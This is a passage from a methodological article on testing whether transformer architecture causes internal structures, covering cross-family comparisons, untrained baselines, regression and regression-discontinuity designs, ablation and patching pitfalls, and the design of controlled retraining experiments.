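| Corpus | More code or more languages may change what the early layers have to handle | Measure separately on code, English and other languages |
| Number of tokens | The boundary may keep moving as training continues | Compare intermediate checkpoints, if the developer released them |
| Tokenizer | A larger vocabulary keeps more words whole, so the early layers have fewer pieces to assemble | Test only on words that both tokenizers keep whole |
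| Optimizer and learning rate | They affect the size of activations, which shifts any measure that depends on scale | Rescale the measure to each model's activations |
| Context length | Long training texts may favour heads that look far back | Compare versions such as Yi-34B and Yi-34B-200K |
| Post-training | Training on conversations may change attention patterns | Compare each assistant with its own base model |

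These mechanisms are hypotheses, and the checks are better at confirming them than at ruling them out. If the gap between the families disappears on words that both tokenizers keep whole, the tokenizer probably explains it. If the gap remains, the tokenizer could still be responsible, because each model was trained with its own tokenizer and changing the test words does not undo the effects of that training.

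Some evidence suggests that post-training belongs on the list. *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) treats the attention pattern in each layer as a network of tokens and calculates how well connected it is. Connectivity averaged 0.472 in six base checkpoints and 0.383 in eight that had gone through instruction tuning or similar post-training. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.003 to 0.177. The two groups are not fully matched, so Noël describes the difference as associated with post-training, not caused by it. Still, a comparison between the base models of one family and the assistants of another is likely to show a gap of this kind whatever the architectures are.

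### Step 2: Look for pairs that break the association

If an architecture produces a pattern, models that share the architecture should show the pattern even when they were trained differently. Such pairs are fairly common, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes several among the 92 open models it lists. OpenLLaMA is an independent reproduction of Meta's original Llama. Most Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on a corpus without duplicate documents. Salesforce's CodeGen models come in versions trained on different mixtures of ordinary text and code. If the pattern differs within a pair, the shared architecture is not enough to produce it.

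Pairs of models that share a recipe and differ in only one component are much rarer, because developers tend to change many things between releases. The section on retraining at large scale describes one such pair, both Olmo models.

Same-design pairs can also limit how much of a gap the architecture could explain. Take the gap between a model with architecture a1 and recipe r1 and a model with a0 and r0. Adding and subtracting the score of the missing model, a0 with r1, gives:

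Y(a1, r1) − Y(a0, r0) = [Y(a1, r1) − Y(a0, r1)] + [Y(a0, r1) − Y(a0, r0)]

The left bracket is the effect of the architecture under recipe r1, and the right bracket is the effect of the recipe under a0. If same-design pairs suggest that recipes change the score by at most d, the architecture's effect lies between the gap minus d and the gap plus d. For the invented gap of 25 points in the two-by-two table, d = 8 would put the architecture's effect between 17 and 33 points. For the early boundary in Llama and Qwen, the average gap is also about 25 points, but Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B differ by that much despite having the same dimensions, so those dimensions could contribute nothing. If the recipes under comparison differ more than those in the pairs, d is too small and the architecture's effect may fall outside these limits.

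Vision research has more material for such comparisons, because many released networks learned from the same image collection, ImageNet. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the representations of 162 models into 50 dimensions each and scored how consistently each dimension recurs in other models. They then compared groups of models that differ mainly in one respect:

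- Sixty-four models had all learned to classify ImageNet pictures but had four kinds of architecture. The kind of architecture explained an estimated 7% of the variance in the score, with an interval from −2% to 29% (p = 0.33).
- Twenty-five models had the same architecture and training images but had learned different tasks. The type of task explained about 60% (p < 0.001), leaving out two models that were the only ones of their type.

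The result for architecture is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. The p-value is corrected for five tests and would be about 0.07 without the correction, and the interval includes moderate effects. But the approach is good because it estimates the influence of architecture and of training separately with the same measure.

Researchers can also compare successive releases from one developer. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Noël found that connectivity in an early layer falls from about 0.90 to 0.08 when an English sentence changes from active to passive. The same collapse occurs in Phi-3.5 but not in Phi-1.5, Phi-2 or Phi-4. All these models learned partly from synthetic text (text written by other models), so synthetic text alone does not produce the collapse. Noël attributes it to a shift in the training data from code to conversation, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison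 does not isolate the effect of the data.

A comparison within Phi-3-mini is more informative about architecture. The collapse occurs in English, while nine other languages show almost no change. Architecture alone cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for every language. Something that varies between languages must also contribute, such as the amount and kind of training text or how the tokenizer splits it.

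### Step 3: Measure untrained networks

A configuration file is enough to build a network of the same design with random weights. This network is untrained, so most of the training recipe cannot affect it. If measurements of two designs already differ before training, the difference comes from the architecture, the initialization method, or the measure itself. Building several networks of each design with different seeds takes little compute.

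Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers often judge them with automatic scores for how well a short description of a feature predicts when it is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models of many sizes and to versions with randomised weights, and found similar scores in many settings. A high average score therefore does not show that the model learned the features, and Heap and colleagues recommend making randomised baselines routine.

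For an architecture claim, it is important to compare the gap in trained models with the gap in untrained ones. If untrained networks show the same gap, the measure probably reflects the network's shape rather than anything it learned. If they show no gap, training produced it, but the cause could be either the training recipe or the way the architecture learns.

The test would be easy to apply to the stage boundaries that Zhang and colleagues reported. If their peak detection also found two boundaries at typical depths in random networks, the boundaries would not be evidence of learned stages. The test would not work for the circuits that Venkatesh measured, because an untrained network cannot do the tasks, so its performance cannot drop.

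### Step 4: Regress over many models

With enough families, a regression can compare designs while adjusting for known differences in recipe. A simple version for model i in family f is:

Y = α + β·A + γ·R + u(f) + ε

Here A is the design feature, R is the set of recipe variables, such as the number of training tokens, u(f) captures whatever members of a family share, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the average difference between designs among models with the same values of R. It equals the causal effect only if R includes every confounder. R should contain only variables that were settled before training, which excludes the final loss because the architecture can affect it. The standard errors should allow for correlation within families.

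Liu and colleagues did a large study of this general kind, but with benchmark scores as the outcome instead of internal structure. They studied 92 transformers without post-training, with up to 110 billion parameters. For each model they recorded design features (such as width, attention type and position encoding) and the composition of the training data. Many developers do not disclose their data, so the team also had each model generate text freely and used that text as a clue to its training data. They then trained decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks.

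A predictor that used the full set of features had a lower error on every benchmark than one that used only parameter and token counts. The reduction ranged from about 3% on a mathematics test to 28% on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. Most of the influential features described size or data, such as the share of code in the corpus. The study calls the effects of architectural choices unrelated to size minor. After correcting for publication bias, it estimates accuracy gains of about 1.5 points for rotary position encoding, 2.3 for a simplified form of normalisation and 3.4 for grouped-query attention, with more uncertainty about the last.

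Liu and colleagues say that their analysis is observational and that causal claims require experiments. Several details support that caution:

- Four developers (EleutherAI, Meta, Salesforce and Alibaba) supplied 56 of the 92 models, and EleutherAI alone supplied 22. The sample contains far fewer independent recipes than models.
- The study tested its predictors by three-fold cross-validation and describes no grouping by family. A predictor could therefore learn from one Pythia model and face its near-twin in the test. A design feature may then help simply because it identifies the family. Holding out whole families would prevent this.
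- Some p-values are below 10⁻¹⁹, but they come from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds on the same models. They show that the calculation is stable, not that the result would hold for new families.
- The team trained models of 460 million parameters to check its conclusions, and these runs mostly agreed with the predictions. But they all used one architecture and varied only the data, so they did not test the estimates for architecture.

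Release date is another confounder. Grouped-query attention is fairly recent, so its 3.4 points may include the effects of other improvements from the same years. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports a regression over vision networks in which transformers appeared to match human behaviour better than convolutional networks did, but the effect vanished when the analysis covered only recent architectures. Training method and amount of data were so closely correlated that the study could not separate their effects. Jalouzot and colleagues also found that release date was the best predictor of similarity between language models. Researchers should therefore repeat a regression on models from a short span of years, even though this leaves fewer models.

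### Step 5: Look for a natural experiment

When a rule unrelated to the outcome decides who gets a treatment, researchers can estimate the treatment's effect without running an experiment. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) found such a rule in tokenizers. They wanted to know how much more probability a model gives to the characters "hello" when they are a single token in its vocabulary than when they are split into "he" and "llo".

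Comparing tokens with strings outside the vocabulary would give a biased answer, because tokenizers favour frequent strings. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces as a new token, which ranks the tokens by order of addition. The developer stops at some number K, for example 32,000. Strings ranked just before and just after K are nearly alike, but only those before it enter the vocabulary. If the model's predictions jump at K, inclusion in the vocabulary is the likely reason.

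This method is called regression discontinuity. The estimate comes from fitting a line with a jump:

Y(v) = α + β·rank(v)/1000 + ψ·W(v) + η(v)

Y(v) is the average log-probability the model gives the characters of string v, W(v) is 1 if v is in the vocabulary and 0 if not, and η(v) is the error. The β term captures the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff K. The method assumes that Y would change smoothly at K if the vocabulary made no difference. Lesci and colleagues used a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff. Their estimates were unstable for windows below 500 but settled with at least 1,000 strings on each side.

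In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 with inclusion and −10.60 without it. Inclusion therefore raised it by 2.88 nats (units of natural logarithm), making the characters roughly 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the increase was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. These figures apply to strings near the cutoff and may differ for very common words.

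The study also shows why subtracting an untrained baseline is a mistake. An untrained network gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V. A string that needs two tokens then gets about 1/V², so the effect of inclusion is at least log V, or about 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000. In the small model, the effect dropped sharply within 2,000 training steps and then slowly grew again. Subtracting 10.4 from the final effect of 2.88 nats would give about −7.5, although inclusion clearly raises the string's probability.

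Regression discontinuity needs only one trained model per estimate, but Lesci and colleagues still had to train their own models. Developers publish the tokens in their vocabularies but usually not the ones that would have been added next, so the published ranking stops at the cutoff.

Architecture seldom offers a comparable cutoff. Building a tokenizer involves thousands of decisions about what to include, and all of them apply within one training run, so everything else about the run stays the same. An architectural choice normally applies to the whole model, so each model is a single observation. A developer might use grouped-query attention only above a certain size, but a family of four or five sizes would have almost no models near the threshold. Developers also choose designs they expect to work well, often after pilot runs, so the choice is not independent of the outcome.

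The best opportunity may be a model whose architecture varies between layers. Some language models alternate between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to nearby tokens. Neighbouring layers of the two kinds share the same data, tokenizer and optimizer, so a systematic difference between them is hard to attribute to the training recipe. However, layers trained together adapt to one another, so the comparison only shows how the two kinds differ within a mixed model. A model made entirely of one kind might develop differently. Lesci and colleagues faced a similar problem with overlapping strings, where including one can affect another, and excluded such strings from their analysis.

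### Step 6: Test the measure on known architectures

All of these comparisons assume that the measure responds to architecture. Han, Poggio and Cheung (*System Identification of Neural Systems*, 2023) tested this assumption for methods neuroscientists use to decide which artificial network most resembles the brain. They replaced the brain recordings with activations from a network whose architecture they knew, then checked whether the methods could identify it among six candidates. The correct candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target and, with one exception, differed only in its seed.

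One method uses linear regression to predict the target's activations from the candidate's. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several. In one case, the recurrent network CORnet-S was the best match for ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist with the same result would have wrongly concluded that the target was recurrent. The other method was CKA, the measure behind Zhang and colleagues' geometry signal. It ranked the correct architecture first for every target, though sometimes by a small margin.

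Both methods did worse on a more general question, whether a target was a convolutional network or a transformer. This question is closer to a typical architecture claim, which concerns a kind of design rather than one exact network. Han and colleagues compared three targets with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, none of which had exactly the target's architecture. The two classes' scores did not differ significantly in 15 of the target layers for CKA and in 10 for linear regression. The answer could therefore depend on which few models a researcher picked.

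The choice of test images also mattered. Natural images and pictures of objects identified the target better than images of texture and noise, although the texture set was also much smaller (135 images against at least 3,000). Han and colleagues suggest designing images to tell architectures apart. In simulations reported in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), images chosen to make the candidate models disagree recovered the true model more often than random images did. Someone comparing language models could likewise choose texts for which the rival explanations predict different results.

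A later study, *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), compared four similarity measures on 35 vision models by how well they separate model families. It scored each measure by d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between families, in units of their spread. Representational similarity analysis, which compares how two models arrange the same images, scored 3.95, while linear regression scored 2.02. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that combining several measures recovers known families better than any single one.

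But a measure that separates families may not be detecting architecture alone. The best measures in the study by Wu and colleagues also separated networks of the same architectural type trained with and without labels, so they respond to training too. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, includes tests of whether a measure detects that networks learned from different labels or relied on different features. A measure that passes these tests is useful for many purposes, but a gap it finds cannot be attributed to architecture without other evidence.

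A suitable test for language models would predict each model's design from the measure alone, using families that weren't used to set the prediction rule. Noël came close to this with a single number from layer 2, which correctly sorted nine models into Phi-3, Qwen, and Llama or Mistral. The same thresholds worked on four further checkpoints. These results are good evidence that the number reflects a model's family, but not that it reflects the model's architecture.

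### What this evidence can rule out

Released models are most useful for refuting claims that an architecture is necessary or sufficient for some pattern, because one sound counterexample is enough. For example, earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, but *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) presented evidence that these connections may not be necessary. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* found a small set of dimensions shared by 19 networks with varied architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, so none of these architectures can be necessary for those dimensions.

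However, most architecture claims are about averages, so counterexamples do not refute them. Grouped-query attention might make circuits more concentrated on average even if some models with it have diffuse circuits. Released models can make such a claim more or less plausible, and same-design pairs can roughly bound the effect. But released models cannot establish the effect's size, or even its direction, unless we assume that the remaining differences in recipe matter little.

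Noël states this limit well: "Cross-family comparisons conflate curriculum with architecture". The claim is about training data, so architecture is the confounder. Noël applies the caveat to a particular result, a 15-fold separation between groups of models, and calls it suggestive until someone runs controlled experiments that train identical architectures on systematically varied data. Yet elsewhere the paper presents the same separation as a way to verify developers' claims about their training. That would require attributing the separation to training data, which Noël's caveat rules out until those experiments are done.

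## What ablation and patching a trained model can show

Unlike comparisons of released models, ablation and patching change something inside a trained model and measure the result. They can show whether a component causes a behaviour in that model, but not whether the model's architecture caused the component or behaviour to develop.

### How the methods work

All of these methods follow the same procedure. A researcher runs the model on a set of prompts and records the output of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the prompts again, replaces that output with some other value a, and lets all later layers recompute from there. The effect is the average change in the loss, a score of how badly the model predicts:

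effect = E[loss with the component set to a − loss with the component untouched]

The methods differ in their choice of a. Suppose the component is a head that may help track names, and the prompt is the one in which John gives Mary a mango.

| Method | What replaces the head's output | What the effect estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The cost of silencing the head altogether, including any constant output that later layers rely on |
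| Mean ablation | Its average output over many prompts | The cost of holding the head at a typical value, so that it no longer responds to the prompt |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | The average cost of passing on information about the wrong prompt |
| Noise injection | Its own output plus random noise | How sensitive the model is to a disturbance of that size at that point |
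| Activation patching | Its output on a matched prompt, such as one where Mary gives the mango to John | How much of the difference between the two answers passes through the head |

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove all of the head's information about the current prompt, because the replacement does not depend on that prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this total ablation. Noise injection is only partial, because it adds noise to the original output instead of replacing it. Patching is also partial, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original.

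### The case for experiments on trained models

Ablation and patching are interventions. In an ablation, the researcher decides what to change and keeps the weights and prompts the same, so a developer's choice of data cannot confound the result the way it can confound a comparison between model families. Anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment, including on models that no outsider could afford to retrain.

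Patching also takes little compute. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks each. Patching these components one at a time takes one run of the model per component for each prompt, and faster methods estimate all the effects together.

A good ablation study can show clearly whether a trained model relies on a particular component. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, explain how models learn patterns in artificial token sequences. Zeroing all these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little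 or no harm, so the damage did not come simply from removing that many heads.

A random control does not show that the components are specific to the task, however. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks. For most tasks, removing the circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and feed-forward blocks. But removing a different task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much. The difference between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Many of these components probably perform general functions that every task needs.

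### Removing a part and training without it

An ablation holds the learned weights fixed. A different architecture would have led training to different weights. Let W(a) stand for the weights that training produces with architecture a, where a1 includes some component C and a0 does not. The two effects are then:

- Ablation: loss(W(a1) with C removed) − loss(W(a1))
- Architecture: loss(W(a0)) − loss(W(a1))

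Ablating C in a trained model removes it after the rest of the network has learned to work with it. A network trained without C may have learned to do the same job in some other way.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes such a change, an extra built-in head that copies text explicitly. Measured on repeated sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of the network has 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size (1.7 billion parameters). The built-in head seems to take over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. Ablating heads in an ordinary model could not have shown this, because ablation leaves the other heads as they were.

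Layer normalisation is a case where the two effects differ enormously. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, normalises the input of every layer. For each token, it subtracts the mean μ of the token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here γ and β are learned constants. Dividing by σ makes the network harder to analyse because σ differs from token to token. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once broke the smallest GPT-2, and further training did not fix it. The loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

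Heimersheim then made the same change gradually, one normalisation step at a time, while continuing to train the model. This fine-tuning used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on a single graphics processor. The result was almost as good as an ordinary GPT-2 with the same amount of extra training:

| Smallest GPT-2 | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on the Pile | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
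| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuned with layer normalisation | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuned without it | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.5% |

OpenWebText and the Pile are collections of text, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage. The fair comparison is with the middle row, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText by itself lowers the loss on that text. Heimersheim estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 corresponds to making the model about a fifth smaller. A difference of that size would matter to a developer, but it is tiny compared with the collapse.

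In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On OpenWebText, the models without layer normalisation had losses between 0.014 and 0.067 higher than the fine-tuned controls. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so layer normalisation probably provides a small lasting benefit. The largest model also failed on a few unusual texts in the Pile, so its average loss there was 130, although its median loss was 1.09, compared with the original model's median of 1.01.

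Ablating layer normalisation would have shown that the trained GPT-2 needs it. But it would be wrong to infer that models of this kind need it, because the other weights had adapted to the rescaling and could learn to work without it after fairly brief further training.

Removing layer normalisation can change a model's internal structure despite the small difference in loss. Earlier work had suggested that certain neurons in GPT-2 regulate the model's confidence through layer normalisation. Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons are inactive in the models without it. A claim about internal structure therefore requires measuring that structure, even when performance hardly changes.

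Fine-tuning does not fully answer the design question either, because it starts from weights that training found with layer normalisation in place. Developers use normalisation mainly to keep training stable, and a model might need it to learn but not afterwards. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, came closer with small models of 1 to 30 million parameters. They mixed normalisation with a fixed rescaling:

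output = g · (normalised input) + (1 − g) · (rescaled input)

Kanavalau and colleagues kept g at 1 for the first 5% of training and then lowered it smoothly to 0. With normalisation removed everywhere except the final step before the output, the loss was 0.7–1.5% higher than in ordinary models, averaged over six seeds. Removing the final step as well was more fragile, because a model without it can reduce its loss just by making its outputs larger. They had to add a penalty to prevent this. Their models still had normalisation early in training, so the experiment does not show what happens to a model that never has it.

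### How other components hide a loss

An ablation can mislead even about a single trained model, partly because other components may compensate for the missing one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, which destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' benefit from repetition. The loss was smallest in GPT-2-large, but this does not show that the model makes little use of induction. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a much larger group of 443 connected heads destroyed 97.1% of the benefit, while removing equally many of the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%.

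Compensation is a particular problem for comparisons between architectures. The same ablation will make heads look less important in a design that compensates better. A count of removals like Venkatesh's therefore partly reflects how well each model compensates.

Researchers call this effect self-repair, which suggests that the model reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler explanation. Some components push against others all the time, and removing a component also removes the reason for the opposition. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons along a scale λ, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each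 of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict. For most of them, a straight line fitted well:

contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when λ is 0. If γ is negative, the unit counteracts the core neurons, and its contribution rises steadily as their signal weakens. If a unit switched on only after damage, its plot would bend instead. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at held-out values reasonably well.

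The experiment covers only one task, and only the word that gives the verdict. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar gradual response in Pythia-410M. Removing ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one after another, steadily weakened heads that suppress copying and made backup heads contribute more.

### Activations unlike any seen in training

An intervention can also put the network into a state that no real prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods do this. In their geometric example, activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle even though both source points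 belong to it.

An intervention that produces activations unlike those from natural inputs does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can lead to a false explanation. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B, choosing A when the sum of the units is positive. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. Suppose a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B. For one such input, the sum rises from 0 to 0.5 and the answer changes to A, as the researcher expected. But the entire increase comes from the third unit, which plays no part in how the network normally recognises A.

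A change in the output therefore does not by itself show that the model normally uses the pathway. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and testing whether its effect depends on context.

### Results that depend on the type of ablation

Li and Janson argue that ablating a component deletes information the model needs and may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the component's information matters. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the component's output. This "optimal" constant carries no information about the prompt, and neither do the replacements used in zero, mean or resample ablation, so any extra damage from those methods must be due to spoofing.

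One study compared ablation methods on name tracking in the smallest GPT-2. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. The correlation with the ranking from activation patching was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Researchers could therefore identify different heads as the most important depending on the method they use.

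The scale λ helps explain this. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 4, and each unit of λ corresponds to a change of 1, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4. This pushes the neuron well past its value for the false statement instead of removing the signal. If the two values were 5 and −5, zero would be the midpoint and the same ablation would remove the signal exactly. So the strength of a zero ablation varies from prompt to prompt without the researcher choosing it.

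The choice of ablation method can also affect how concentrated a circuit appears. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining performance required keeping more components when the rest were zeroed than when they were set to their means. Li and Subramani's main findings, however, held under both zero and mean ablation. Two architectures may differ in how large their average activations are, so a gap that appears only under zero ablation is weak evidence that they learned different things.

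### Intervening on a structure during training

Researchers can also intervene while a structure is forming, which, unlike ablating a trained model, lets the other weights adapt. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Earlier studies had found that removing these heads from a trained model does more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues point out that such a structure could still be a leftover from early training that the model no longer uses but cannot easily do without.

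They added a term to the loss that training minimises:

loss = prediction loss + λ · (attention between grammatically linked words)

This λ is unrelated to the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues. A positive value discourages the attention pattern and a negative value encourages it. The results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Treatment of the pattern | Prediction loss | Accuracy on grammar test |
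|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Discouraging the pattern throughout training made the model worse at grammar, even though it had time to find a substitute. This is better evidence that the pattern matters than an ablation could give. But Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the pattern necessary for grammatical ability. The model had to choose the acceptable sentence from each pair, so its 67% accuracy is still well above chance, and they acknowledge that it finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discourages useful attention between related words in general, so the loss of specialised heads may not be the only cause of the damage.

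Induction heads usually appear at about the same time as the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which had led researchers to suspect that the ability depends on the heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) intervened on the heads by training models with 1 billion parameters and ignoring the loss on any token that the model could predict by copying an earlier sequence. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads. After 5,000 steps, their accuracy at repeating random sequences was 13%, compared with 94% for both an ordinary model and a control that ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

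The models could still learn from examples when the answer was not in the prompt. Across 34 such tasks, their final accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. This ability therefore does not require strong induction heads, although the weak ones that remained may have helped. The main results use one seed, with two additional runs under a different computing setup.

Both studies kept the architecture the same and changed the loss, which is part of the training recipe. They can still support part of an argument about architecture, because the results for BERT suggest that a model may handle grammar less well if its design weakens grammatical attention. Whether any design does weaken it has not been tested.

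Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small networks with two attention layers to label a picture by finding the matching picture earlier in the sequence. The ability appeared suddenly. To find out why, they intervened directly on activations, supplying the correct result of one part of the computation from the start of training and letting the network learn the rest. They call this method clamping.

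In the normal network, the sudden improvement took about 200,000 training steps. With the first layer's work supplied, it took about 75,000. When the network had only to learn to copy the label, the improvement was smooth. Singh and colleagues conclude that three abilities must develop together: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the current picture to an earlier one, and copying the label. None of them helps much without the others, which would explain the sudden jump. Clamping shows how the parts of this network depend on one another, but every run had the same layers and the same type of attention, so it does not show how another design would learn.

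Another of their experiments comes close to a test of architecture. They trained the network with only one of the eight heads in its second layer switched on, which amounts to a change of design because a layer with seven heads permanently off computes the same thing as a layer with one head. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full network. In the fully trained network, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Ablation alone would therefore not have revealed the main benefit of the extra heads, which was faster learning. However, all the runs started from the same random weights, so they do not show how much the difference in speed would vary between seeds.

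## Designing a controlled retraining

In a controlled retraining, a researcher trains from scratch two or more models that differ in one architectural choice, and either keeps the rest of the recipe the same or tunes it equally well for each. Each condition is called an arm. Because the researcher chooses which architecture goes with which recipe, the experiment can fill the cells of the two-by-two table that released models leave empty. The design decisions come up in roughly the following order.

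### Reduce the claim to one change in the code

Venkatesh's claim that grouped-query attention produces more concentrated circuits could be tested by training the Qwen2.5-1.5B design twice. In that model, the 12 query heads in each layer share 2 key-value heads. One run would keep the 2 key-value heads, and the other would use 12. Both runs would use the same data and tokenizer, and would also match on everything else that separates Qwen2.5 from Pythia.

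Some proposals already have this form. An attention head's output for a token is a weighted sum of the value vectors of that token and earlier ones. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, observed that this output tends to point in a similar direction to the token's own value vector, and proposed removing the part that does:

z = y − (y · v / ‖v‖²) v

Here y is the head's usual output, v is the token's own value vector, and z is the new output. The change takes two lines of code.

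Other architectural changes introduce additional differences between the models, some of which can be avoided. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which run the same block of layers several times. One looped model ran 4 layers 8 times, and its ordinary counterpart had 32 different layers. Looping necessarily reduces the number of parameters, here from 25.7 million to 3.2 million. But the looped model also had learned vectors that marked each pass, and some of its weights started at zero. The experiment could have used the zero initialisation in both models.

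Before training, it helps to print every weight matrix and setting in both arms. If the arms differ in a way the claim does not mention, either the code or the claim has to change.

### Decide what to hold equal

Two architectures can rarely match in every respect. A researcher has to choose what to hold equal, and each choice asks a different question:

| Held equal | Question |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Which design does more with a given number of weights? |
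| Training compute | Which design does more with a given amount of calculation? |
| Tokens | What does each design learn from the same text? |
| Final loss | Do models that predict text equally well differ in other ways? |

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows how much the choice matters. It trained looped and ordinary language models on 250 billion tokens each. A 12-layer model looped twice has as many parameters as an ordinary 12-layer model, but needs as much compute as a 24-layer one:

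| | 12 layers | 12 layers, looped twice | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 |
| Factual questions from memory | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | 26.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 35.7 | 51.2 | 47.5 |

The study found that looping improves memory for facts at equal parameters, worsens it at equal compute, and makes almost no difference between checkpoints with the same loss. All three results are correct, so the claim that looping improves memory means little unless it specifies what was held equal.

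Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward weights for each token, give a similar result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), such a model beat an ordinary model that did the same amount of computation per token. It lost to an ordinary model that had the same number of parameters but did about 93 times as much feed-forward computation.

For a claim about internal structure, it is usually best to start by training the models on the same number of tokens and keeping their depth and width the same, because this changes the least. In the grouped-query example, going from 12 key-value heads to 2 shrinks the key and value matrices to a sixth of their size. A further arm could use the saved parameters to widen the feed-forward network, which would show whether the result depends on model size.

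### Why equal loss is risky

Matching models on final loss avoids comparing a good model with a bad one, but it can produce a spurious difference between architectures, because the architecture itself affects the loss.

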